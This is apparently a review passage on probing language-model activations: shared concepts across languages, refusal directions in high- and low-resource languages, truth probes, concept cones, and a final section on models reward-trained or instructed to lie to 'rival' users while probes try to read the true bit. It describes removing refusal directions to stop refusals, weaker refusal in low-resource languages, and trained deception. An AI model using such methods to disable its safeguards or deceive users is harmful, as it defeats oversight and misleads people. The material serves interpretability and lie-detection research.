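Research on simpler concepts has gone further in separating language from meaning. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how models translate single words. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a word to translate. They used activation patching, as Marks and Tegmark did in their experiment with Toronto and Chicago.

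In the main example, the source prompt asks for "book" from German into Italian and the target prompt asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the source prompt and inserted it at the same layer of the target run. The answer from Llama-2-7B depended on the layer:

| Layer of the inserted activation | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
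| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| after 16 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the inserted activation changes the answer's language but not its meaning. So by layer 12 the last token already encodes the output language, and the concept appears there a few layers later.

Dumas and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The model could represent the concept and the language separately, or it could have a separate representation of "book" for each language and translate between each pair. To decide between them, they changed the position of the patch, taking activations over the word to be translated, from a given layer onwards, and inserting them over the French word for "lemon". The model now answered "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

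They then replaced the single source with the average activation from five prompts, which expressed the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own unrelated representation of a concept such as "book", the average should be a useless mixture. Instead, the probability of the right Chinese word rose. The same happened in six other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, which was trained to be multilingual. In another test, the model wrote definitions of concepts from the averaged activations, and these were slightly closer to dictionary entries than definitions from a single language.

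Dumas and colleagues illustrate the case of separate representations with a sum, z_C + z_l, of a concept vector and a language vector. In the terms used for truth, this is a pure offset, since language moves every concept by the same amount. But their result is also what one would expect if each concept had a language-specific part as well:

activation = z_C + z_l + w_{C,l}

Averaging over five languages leaves the shared part z_C unchanged. If the language-specific parts w are about equally long and unrelated to each other, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The averaged activation would then represent the concept more cleanly than any single one. In a control experiment, averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help. The averaging over languages therefore probably removes something that varies with the language, such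 as second meanings that a word has in one language but not in another. The experiment rules out concepts with no shared part, but concepts could still have a smaller language-specific part.

The words were also simple, and Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Steering with English vectors

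Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) seem to contradict this conclusion in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had larger models (27 to 70 billion parameters, plus the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x22B) write whole sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

The steering experiment used 72 words, such as "animal", with ten sentences for each word in each language. The topic vector for a word is the average activation on these sentences minus the average on a contrasting set. This vector was added to the activations while the model continued an open-ended prompt, along with a language vector that pushed towards the intended output language. Steering counted as successful if the word appeared in the output and the text stayed coherent.

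Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that if the model's concepts were shared equally among languages, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

Topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine of about 0.8, and adding the language vectors made them even more similar. If all five languages had equally long vectors and every pair had this cosine, the shared part would account for 84% of each vector's squared length and the language-specific part for 16%. The true shared part may be larger, because estimates from ten sentences are noisy and noise lowers the cosine.

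Schut and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which words the models were close to producing. When the models wrote French or Dutch, English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared in the middle layers. In Aya and Llama, English equivalents of words such as "the" and "in" appeared much less often.

In a last experiment, the researchers mixed the activations for a question about a country's capital in two languages, for instance 70% Dutch and 30% English. The model still named the right city about as often as it did with each language on its own. The language of the answer did change, and it tended to be English.

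### Whether the two findings conflict

Both studies found that languages share a large part of each concept, but neither found that they share all of it. Schut and colleagues' steering result gives some evidence for sharing. If the model needed a specifically French concept of "animal" to write about animals in French, a French vector should have worked best there, but it did not.

Researchers mainly disagree about whether the shared part is language-neutral or is the English representation. The logit lens cannot settle this because it expresses every activation as tokens. Even if a model trained mainly on English represents water in a language-neutral way, the lens will still show a word for it, most likely an English one.

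The advantage of English vectors is stronger evidence, but it could also arise because they are the best estimates of a neutral concept. A vector from language l is a noisy estimate of t_G + u_l, and the noise is probably lowest in English, which the models process best. English words also split into fewer tokens, averaging 1.4 in Llama-3.1-70B compared with about 2 in French, German and Dutch.

Dumas and colleagues' average contained no English input and still improved the translation. But they compared it with a single German source, not with the English word, so the average may have been closer to English than the German source was. To separate these explanations, one could steer the same model with the English vector, the average of the non-English vectors, and an average of the same number of English samples.

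Schut and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference. A one-word translation task has one right answer, while an open-ended sentence has many, and a model may encode a concept in several ways but use only one of them when it writes. For truth probes, this means that languages may share a truth direction in statements the model reads without sharing one in answers it writes.

### Refusal across languages

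Refusal of harmful requests also has a concept direction. This refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured just after the request ends. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed it in 14 languages from machine-translated requests. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

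The directions from different languages were roughly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarities were consistently high at the layer and token where Wang and colleagues extracted them, and peaked around layer 12. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai affected refusals in the other safety-aligned languages about as strongly as the English direction did. The exception was Yoruba, in which the models seldom refused even without intervention and directions from other languages had less effect.

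Although the directions were parallel, harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette score. For each activation, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to its own group and b is the average distance to the other group. The average score over all activations is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

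| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Language can change the length of a concept vector, relative to the spread of activations around it, without changing its direction. This makes a probe less accurate but does not reverse its predictions. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 in English and the vector is half as long in another language, relative to the spread, the AUROC in that language is about 0.85, assuming normally distributed activations. Subtracting averages cannot restore the lost accuracy.

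The silhouette score is a crude measure of the effect. It uses distances in all dimensions, so it can be low even when the groups are well separated along one direction. Yoruba scores higher than German in two of the three models, even though the models refuse far less in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compact but poorly separated groups.

Two choices in the method probably make the directions look more alike across languages. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so they compared languages on cases where its behaviour was already similar. They also read the activations over formatting tokens that follow the request and are the same in every language. The model is about to reply at that point, so the direction may represent the planned refusal more than the harmfulness of the request. They describe refusal as a later step than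 recognising harm. A language-general plan to refuse would not imply that harmfulness, let alone truth, has one direction in every language.

### Graded sharing in low-resource languages

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for which much less text exists. The only model tested, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, refused reliably in English, somewhat reliably in Belarusian, and rarely in Bashkir and Tajik.

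Ivanova measured transfer by dividing the change a direction produced in the model's refusals by the largest possible change. A score of 1 means complete transfer, and 0 means no effect. The scores below are derived from Ivanova's results.

| Direction from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
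| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works in every target language, while the Bashkir direction works in almost none and fails even in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with rare refusals fail on every target, but the Tajik direction is an exception. It produced 63% of the possible effect in Belarusian and 30% in English, and the confidence intervals show that both effects are real. The scores for Bashkir and Tajik as targets are less certain. Each score is divided by the possible change in the target language, which was small for these two, so small differences become large numbers such as −1.30.

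The cosines between directions only partly match how well the directions transfer between languages. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, yet the English direction had a strong effect in Bashkir. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out that the two languages share something the model uses.

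The shared part may exist in Bashkir but be weak. A difference of means from a limited number of Bashkir requests would then consist mostly of noise and other differences between the two sets of requests, so its cosine with the English direction would be near zero. The English direction would still be a good estimate of the shared part. This would explain why, in the table, the English direction transfers to Bashkir but the Bashkir direction does not transfer to English.

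Ivanova found another explanation by comparing all the layers. The Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25, so comparing all languages at layer 30 misses part of the similarity. Translation quality is also a concern, because a badly translated harmful request may no longer be harmful. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helped least with Bashkir.

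### How the shared part varies

The effect of layer is clearest for single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the activation at the last token encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the order depends on the task. Schut and colleagues' topic vectors were most similar across languages in the early middle layers. A decline in similarity towards the end makes sense because the last layers have to choose words in a particular language. For truth, Bürger and colleagues measured German at only one layer per model, so their results cannot show whether the shared part changes across layers in the same way.

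Among models, the training languages seem to make a difference. Schut and colleagues counted how often an English equivalent appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote a Mandarin word:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words preceded by English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | English | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5, without Mandarin | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8, without Mandarin | 55% |
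| Aya-23-35B | 23, with Mandarin | 41% |

Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya does not fit this explanation, since it has half as many parameters as Llama but relies on English the least. The number of training languages is a plausible cause, but a comparison of four models from four developers cannot establish it.

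Kim and Lee tested whether training data affects the language directions themselves. They assigned each token in a model's vocabulary to the closest language direction, then measured what share of the tokens assigned to Chinese were Chinese. The share was 16.4% in three models trained on much Chinese text and 3.9% in two trained mainly on English. Kim and Lee conclude that training affected the models' geometry. That is possible, but developers who expect Chinese text also put more Chinese tokens into the vocabulary, which alone would raise the share.

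Ivanova's languages can be compared by how much text is available in each. Resource classes run from 0 to 5, with 5 for the languages that have the most data and tools.

| Language | Resource class | Silhouette score | Refusal direction compared with English at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | (reference) |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | closely aligned |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | diverges |
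| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | diverges |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | perpendicular |

The separation between harmful and harmless requests shrinks steadily as the resource class falls. But the class describes a language's resources in general, not its share of Qwen's training data. Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian. Languages with little text usually get little safety training too, so we can't tell from the table which shortage weakens the refusal direction.

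A similar comparison for truth would also have to account for gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that learned a fact only from English text may be unable to classify the Bashkir version as true or false. True and false Bashkir statements would then lie close together even if the model's truth direction carried over well to Bashkir. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping only statements that the model classifies correctly in both languages, though few statements might be left for languages with little training data.

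## Proposals for more than two dimensions

Bürger and colleagues found two significant principal components in their truth vectors, but a direction outside the plane they span still separated true compound statements from false ones. The same data therefore suggest two dimensions by one method and at least three by another. Other researchers, counting dimensions in different ways, have proposed structures including a plane in which "true" and "false" have separate directions, and a cone of up to five dimensions in which every direction has the same effect.

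### Four ways to count dimensions

When researchers apply principal component analysis to the truth vectors of several contexts, each component i has a singular value s_i, which measures how far the vectors extend along it. The component explains this share of the variance:

p_i = s_i² / (s_1² + s_2² + …)

The count includes only directions with a significant share. There is no fixed threshold for "significant", but one reasonable method is to shuffle the truth labels, repeat the calculation, and keep only the directions that explain more than their shuffled counterparts.

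Another method counts the dimensions that a set of probe directions spans, which is their rank. Two probes fitted on real data are never exactly parallel, so their rank is always 2, and this number reveals nothing. An effective rank is more informative because it gives weak dimensions less weight. One version, the participation ratio, is

(s_1² + s_2² + …)² / (s_1⁴ + s_2⁴ + …)

For two unit vectors with cosine c, the participation ratio is 2 / (1 + c²), which is 1 if they are parallel or opposite and 2 if they are perpendicular. Another version is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), the exponential of the entropy of the shares p_i.

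In a removal test, researchers fit a truth probe, project its direction out of all activations, and fit a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until the new probe does no better than chance on held-out statements, then count the directions removed. The count depends on the kind of probe. Removing the difference of means makes the true and false averages equal. If the activations are normally distributed, every remaining direction then has an AUROC of 0.5, so the count within one context is always 1. Logistic regression usually finds a somewhat different direction, so removing it leaves part of the difference between the averages, and the next probe still does better than chance.

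Finally, researchers can add perpendicular directions to the activations and count how many change the model's answers. This method finds directions that affect the answers even if true and false statements don't differ along them.

### One dataset, several answers

Suppose activations have three entries, the affirmative truth vector is (2, 1, 0) and the negated one is (2, −1, 0). Then t_G is (2, 0, 0) and t_P is (0, 1, 0). Suppose also that the average activation is zero for both kinds of statement, and that the model answers "Yes" when the first and third entries sum to more than zero.

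| Method | Count | Axes found |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components explaining at least 10% | 2 | first and second |
| Principal components explaining at least 25% | 1 | first |
| Effective rank, participation ratio | 1.47 | first and second |
| Effective rank, entropy | 1.65 | first and second |
| Removal of t_G, new probe fitted on both polarities together | 1 | first |
| Removal of t_G, new probe fitted on each polarity separately | 2 | first and second |
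| Adding each axis to the activations | 2 | first and third |

After t_G is removed, true and false statements still differ along the second axis, but in opposite directions for the two polarities. A probe fitted on both polarities together can't separate true from false statements, while a probe fitted on either polarity alone works well. Adding directions also gives a count of two, but the two include the third axis, along which true and false statements don't differ, instead of the second. Two studies can therefore report the same number of dimensions but describe different ones.

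### A class for statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with one direction and one threshold has to label every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that some statements fall outside a model's knowledge. They define a statement as true if the support for it in the model's knowledge reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and "neither" otherwise.

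Outsiders rarely know what a model has learned, so the researchers wrote the third class with invented names. A program learned which letter sequences are common in real names and generated new names for sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." The researchers removed names that turned up in databases or Google searches. Their three datasets, about cities, medicines and word meanings, contain 22,655 affirmative and negated statements. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

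Their probe also drops the assumption that the last token is the best place to read truth. It uses multiple-instance learning, a method that trains on labelled groups of examples, called bags, instead of on individually labelled examples. Here a bag holds the activations over all the tokens of one statement. For a probe that detects true statements, a positive bag is one in which at least one token carries the signal, and a negative bag is one in which no token does. Training has three stages:

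1. Fit a linear classifier that tries to give every token in the negative bags a score of −1 or less. The average token in a positive bag of n tokens should score at least (2 − n)/n, which is the average if one token scores +1 and the rest score −1. For eight tokens, this is −0.75.
2. Use this classifier to score the tokens in the positive bags. Tokens with high scores keep the positive label if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens become negative.
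3. Forget the bags and fit an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one such probe for each class and combined the three scores into probabilities. A calibration step lets the combined probe abstain when the evidence doesn't favour a single class.

They measured performance with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ones. Without abstentions, probes trained on cities averaged 0.96 on new city statements but only 0.62 on medicines. Probes trained on word meanings transferred better, scoring 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. Difference-of-means probes often labelled statements about invented places true or false with high confidence, even with a similar option to abstain. A three-class probe is therefore useful for detecting when a model has no information.

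Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the "is true" and "is false" directions had a negative cosine but were not opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.73 for ordinary linear classifiers at the last token and 1.93 for the multiple-instance probe. They conclude that models represent true and false as related concepts that span a plane.

Two directions with an effective rank close to 2 may not be nearly perpendicular, because the angle that gives a particular effective rank depends on the formula. The table lists the cosine between two vectors of length 1 that would give each value.

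| Formula for effective rank | Cosine if 1.73 | Cosine if 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | −0.40 | −0.19 |
| Entropy, with shares of s_i² | −0.53 | −0.27 |
| Entropy, with shares of s_i | −0.82 | −0.50 |

By the last formula, two directions with a cosine of −0.82 have an effective rank of 1.73, although most people would call them roughly opposite.

### How the third class creates a second dimension

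The "is true" probe separates true statements from both false and "neither" statements, so its direction depends on where the "neither" statements lie. Suppose that truth has a single axis, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and that "neither" statements lie off this axis at (0, y). If the classes are the same size and the probes use the difference of means, "is true" points along (3, −y) and "is false" along (−3, −y).

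| Position of "neither" | Cosine of "is true" and "is false" | Effective rank (participation ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | −1 | 1 |
| y = 1 | −0.80 | 1.22 |
| y = 2 | −0.38 | 1.74 |
| y = 2.5 | −0.18 | 1.94 |
| y = 3 | 0 | 2 |

True and false are exact opposites in every row. Only the third class, "neither", moves, and this raises the effective rank from 1 to 2. When "neither" statements lie two to two and a half times as far from the midpoint as true and false ones do, this one-axis model gives the values that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report.

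The difference between the two directions is (6, 0), the ordinary truth axis. Their sum is (0, −2y), which points away from the third class, made up of invented names. The second axis may therefore represent whether the model recognises the names, which has little to do with truth.

The multiple-instance probe adds another shared component because its last stage labels "The city of Riga is in" as negative for both "is true" and "is false", so both probes also learn to tell the end of a claim from its beginning. This pushes their directions towards each other and could explain why the multiple-instance probe has the higher effective rank. These calculations are only approximate, since the classifiers Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used depend mostly on examples near the boundary, not on averages, but they show that the published ranks don't rule out a single truth axis.

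This plane also differs from Bürger and colleagues' plane. All three datasets contain similar numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so the polarity-sensitive direction should largely cancel out of both probes.

Changing the third class of statements would directly test whether the second dimension comes from unfamiliar names. If it does, the dimension should shrink or turn when the names are real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest statements about events after a model's training, or statements people are unsure about, as more natural examples of this class.

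Related work varies the treatment of the third class, "neither" statements. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe to separate true statements from all others, then change the definition of "true" and measure how far the boundary moves. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the definition by counting some "neither" statements as true, and distinguishes familiar ones, such as claims from fiction, from unfamiliar ones. It finds that familiarity is associated with greater stability, and that superficial features of the wording can't fully explain the difference. This makes it unlikely that "neither" is a single place in activation space, so the angle between "is true" and "is false" probably depends on which kind of statement a researcher picks.

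Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether models use the "is true" direction. They added it to the activation just before the word that completes a claim and measured how much more the probability of the right word changed than that of a random word. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for the multiple-instance direction, 0.41 for the direction from TTPD (the classifier built on t_G) and 0.16 for the difference of means. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap widely. The test didn't include the "is false" direction, so it doesn't show that the models use a second dimension.

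### Concept cones in work on refusal

The cone proposal started with refusal. Earlier work had found that removing one direction from a model's activations largely stops it from refusing requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether there are other directions with the same effect. They defined a concept cone as all the non-negative combinations of k perpendicular vectors b_1, …, b_k of length 1:

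λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_k b_k, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

Adding more of any direction in the cone must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop refusals without affecting the model's answers to harmless requests. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a direction would have the opposite effect.

The difference of means can find only one direction, so Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for several. They started from k random vectors b_i and defined a loss that decreases as the directions better meet the conditions. At each step, they calculated the loss for the b_i, which form the edges of the cone, and for random directions inside it. They then adjusted the b_i to reduce the loss and made them perpendicular again.

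They then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone. Cones with up to five dimensions worked in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, particularly in small models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions because their activations have more entries, with 5,120 in the largest Qwen model tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

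Perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one leaves the score along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new values from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this criterion, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, so they aren't simply copies of each other.

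### Concept cones for truth

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to truth. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models simple affirmative statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for "Yes" if the statement was true and "No" otherwise. The loss has three terms:

- Addition: after adding the direction to a false statement's activations, the model should answer "Yes".
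- Removal: after projecting the direction out of a true statement's activations, the model should answer "No".
- Retention: on ordinary instructions, the probabilities of the next 30 tokens should barely change.

Directions were most effective at 60 to 75% of the model's depth, so the search used those layers. Yu and colleagues then sampled 64 directions from each cone and removed them at every layer and token. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

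| Dimensions of the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

The interventions changed the model's output on ordinary instructions only slightly. The average divergence from the original output was 0.026 to 0.045, well under the limit of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues had set.

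They say that more dimensions generally improve the model's response, but one dimension already switches at least 98.6% of the answers in every model, so there was almost no room for improvement. The results for the smallest Qwen model probably reflect a failed search more than the model's geometry. Its four-dimensional cone switched 79% of the answers, and that cone contains two-dimensional ones, such as the one between b_1 + b_2 and b_3 + b_4. A better search would probably have found a two-dimensional cone that switched more than 45% of them.

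Switching every answer is also suspicious if the intervention is meant to remove information about truth. A model that could no longer tell true from false should guess, and would get about half its answers wrong if it had no preference for either word. Here the model answered "No" to nearly every true statement, which is what the loss had trained the directions to make it do. If it also answers "No" to every false statement, the intervention has created a bias towards "No" and may not have affected information about truth. The rates do not show whether this happened because they count only correct answers that became wrong.

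A direction that encodes "Yes" versus "No" could satisfy all three terms, since "Yes" always means "true" in these prompts and ordinary instructions rarely call for either word. When Yu and colleagues allowed any word as an answer, the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. This suggests that the directions encode something more abstract than an English word, but they could still encode the answer the model is about to give.

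The experiment also reveals little about the cone's shape. Removing b is the same operation as removing −b, so reversing the directions' signs would not change the rates above. Only adding directions can show that the coefficients must be non-negative.

Even then, a cone can arise from a single direction. If the model's preference for "Yes" depends on the inner product of the activation with one vector w, every direction with a positive inner product with w makes "Yes" more likely. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with w. Adding any of them has 45% of the effect of adding w, and adding about twice as much matches the effect of w. Yu and colleagues required their vectors to be perpendicular but did not apply the stricter independence criterion from the work on refusal.

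They take the cosines between the cone's vectors and the difference-of-means direction as evidence that this direction covers only one part of truth. In Gemma 9B, b_1 had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the other vectors had cosines of about 10⁻⁹. But random vectors with this many dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02, so values this small are very unlikely to reflect the model itself. The procedure probably forced these vectors to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

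Yu and colleagues' method doesn't produce a cone for every concept. They found no meaningful cone for sentiment, and for toxicity they could not find even one valid direction to start from.

### A plane or a cone

In the polarity plane, context determines the sign of a direction such as t_P, whereas every direction in a cone should have the same effect in every context. Distinguishing the two shapes therefore requires testing several contexts.

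On affirmative statements, t_G and t_P both point from false to true, as does every non-negative combination of them. A cone found using only affirmative statements could therefore contain t_P and would then fail on negated ones. The polarity plane always contains a cone of directions that work as probes for both polarities. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this cone extends on either side of t_G by an angle whose tangent is |t_G| / |t_P|. The angle is 63 degrees if t_P is half as long as t_G and 27 degrees if t_P is twice as long.

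*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how training after the initial text-prediction phase changes models, gives another example of the polarity plane. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average. The gaps were 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 if the scores are normally distributed. Other probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly, so the models did represent the truth of these statements, but along a different direction.

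| Finding | Shape it fits |
|---|---|
| t_P reverses on negated statements (Bürger and colleagues) | polarity plane |
| Probes trained on simple statements reverse on negated ones (*Represented but misread*) | polarity plane |
| Several directions both cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed (Wollschläger and colleagues) | cone, though without a test of contexts that might reverse it |
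| Removing any of several directions turns "Yes" into "No" (Yu and colleagues) | cone, polarity plane or a single answer direction |
| "Is true" and "is false" are not opposites (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | one truth axis and a separate axis for unfamiliar names, or a plane of truth |

Two changes to Yu and colleagues' experiment would narrow down the explanations for their result. They could add the same directions to the activations of negated statements, where a direction like t_P should push the model's answers the wrong way. They could also ask the model to answer "No" when a statement is true. A truth direction should then make "No" more likely, while a direction for the answer "Yes" would still produce "Yes". Adding each b_i on its own would show whether the cone mixes truth directions with answer directions, or includes directions that work only for cities or only for animals.

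## Why probes trained in one context leave the concept undetermined

In Yu and colleagues' prompts, "Yes" always meant "true", so their experiment could not distinguish a truth direction from a direction for "Yes". The same problem arises for any probe when two properties always occur together in its training data.

### Two labels, one probe

A fitting method uses only activations and labels. If two properties have the same value in every training example, their labels are identical, and the method returns the same probe for both. It is a "truth" probe only because the researcher chose that name. Testing on new examples from the same context doesn't show which property the probe detects, because the two properties coincide there too, so a perfect score is equally good evidence for either one.

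| Training data | Truth coincides with | The two disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative sentences | the truth of the claim without "not" (τp) | negated sentences |
| Honest instructions | the prescribed answer (τs) | instructions to lie |

This argument is about labels, so it does not show what the model represents. If the model represented only truth, the probe would detect truth, although its training data would not be enough to confirm this. If the model represents both properties, whether a difference-of-means probe reverses depends on which component is longer, as with negation.

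The control task, a common safeguard, doesn't detect this problem. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, it assigns random labels to words to test whether a probe could succeed by memorising them. A probe that reads the prescribed answer would pass this test because it hasn't memorised anything.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, in the addition task, the models learned to call a sum true on "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained on "Alice" prompts could therefore have learned either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. On "Bob" prompts where the two differed, probes in middle layers usually followed the correct answer,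 while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well in its training context as at the best layer, which can be chosen without examples of wrong answers.

### A game with a secret bit

Jayabahu's unreviewed, single-author preprint of September 2026 studies a simpler case in which the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It must reply with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial.

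The table shows the labels for one pair of trials in which the bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the truth for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if it comes first in the alphabet, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | the model's letter, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

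Without the code, the model would answer with the digit itself, and a probe could not distinguish the answer's meaning from the symbol the model is about to write. The letters and their order change at random, so the prescribed letter is almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some models learned to deceive rivals through reinforcement learning, which originally gave a reward of +1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a true one. Others only received a system prompt telling them to deceive rivals. At each layer, Jayabahu trained two logistic regression probes to predict the bit from the activation at the last prompt token, just before the answer. One probe was trained on ally trials alone and the other on both ally and rival trials.

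### The proof that the two scores sum to one

A "truth" probe and a "prescribed answer" probe trained on ally trials are the same probe, because the true bit and the prescribed answer always match on those trials. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit.

Suppose that the bit is 1 in three rival trials and 0 in two, which gives six pairs with one trial of each class, and that the probe scores the trial with bit 1 higher in only one of them. Its AUROC for truth is 1/6. For the prescribed answer, the two classes swap places, so the other five pairs now count as correct and the AUROC is 5/6. A tie counts as half in both cases. For any set of trials, therefore,

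AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu's measurements match this equation to within rounding error at all 751 combinations of run and layer. The equation holds for any scores, so the match only confirms that the code works.

### The same activations, read by two probes

The table gives the AUROC for truth at the final layer, on rival trials that neither probe saw in training.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
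|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the true bit is still linearly readable in the first four models, from the same activations used for the third column. Someone who saw only the third column would conclude that the truth was hidden or lost in these models.

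Each model in the last two rows gave rivals the same bit every time, whatever the truth was. They look like partial deceivers only because the secret bit was 1 in about half the trials, which made half of their answers false. The probes trained on ally trials did not reverse in these models, although the labels were just as ambiguous. The ambiguity therefore doesn't determine which property a given probe will follow.

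The ally-trained probes reversed only in later layers, as truth probes did in Campbell and colleagues' experiment on instructed lying. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 to 0.008 at layer 27. The probe trained on both kinds of trial reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there.

At the final layer, the cosine between this probe and the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59 in four reward-trained models. It would have been −1 if this probe were the ally-trained probe with its sign changed. Changing the sign would also misrank the ally trials on which the ally-trained probe was trained.

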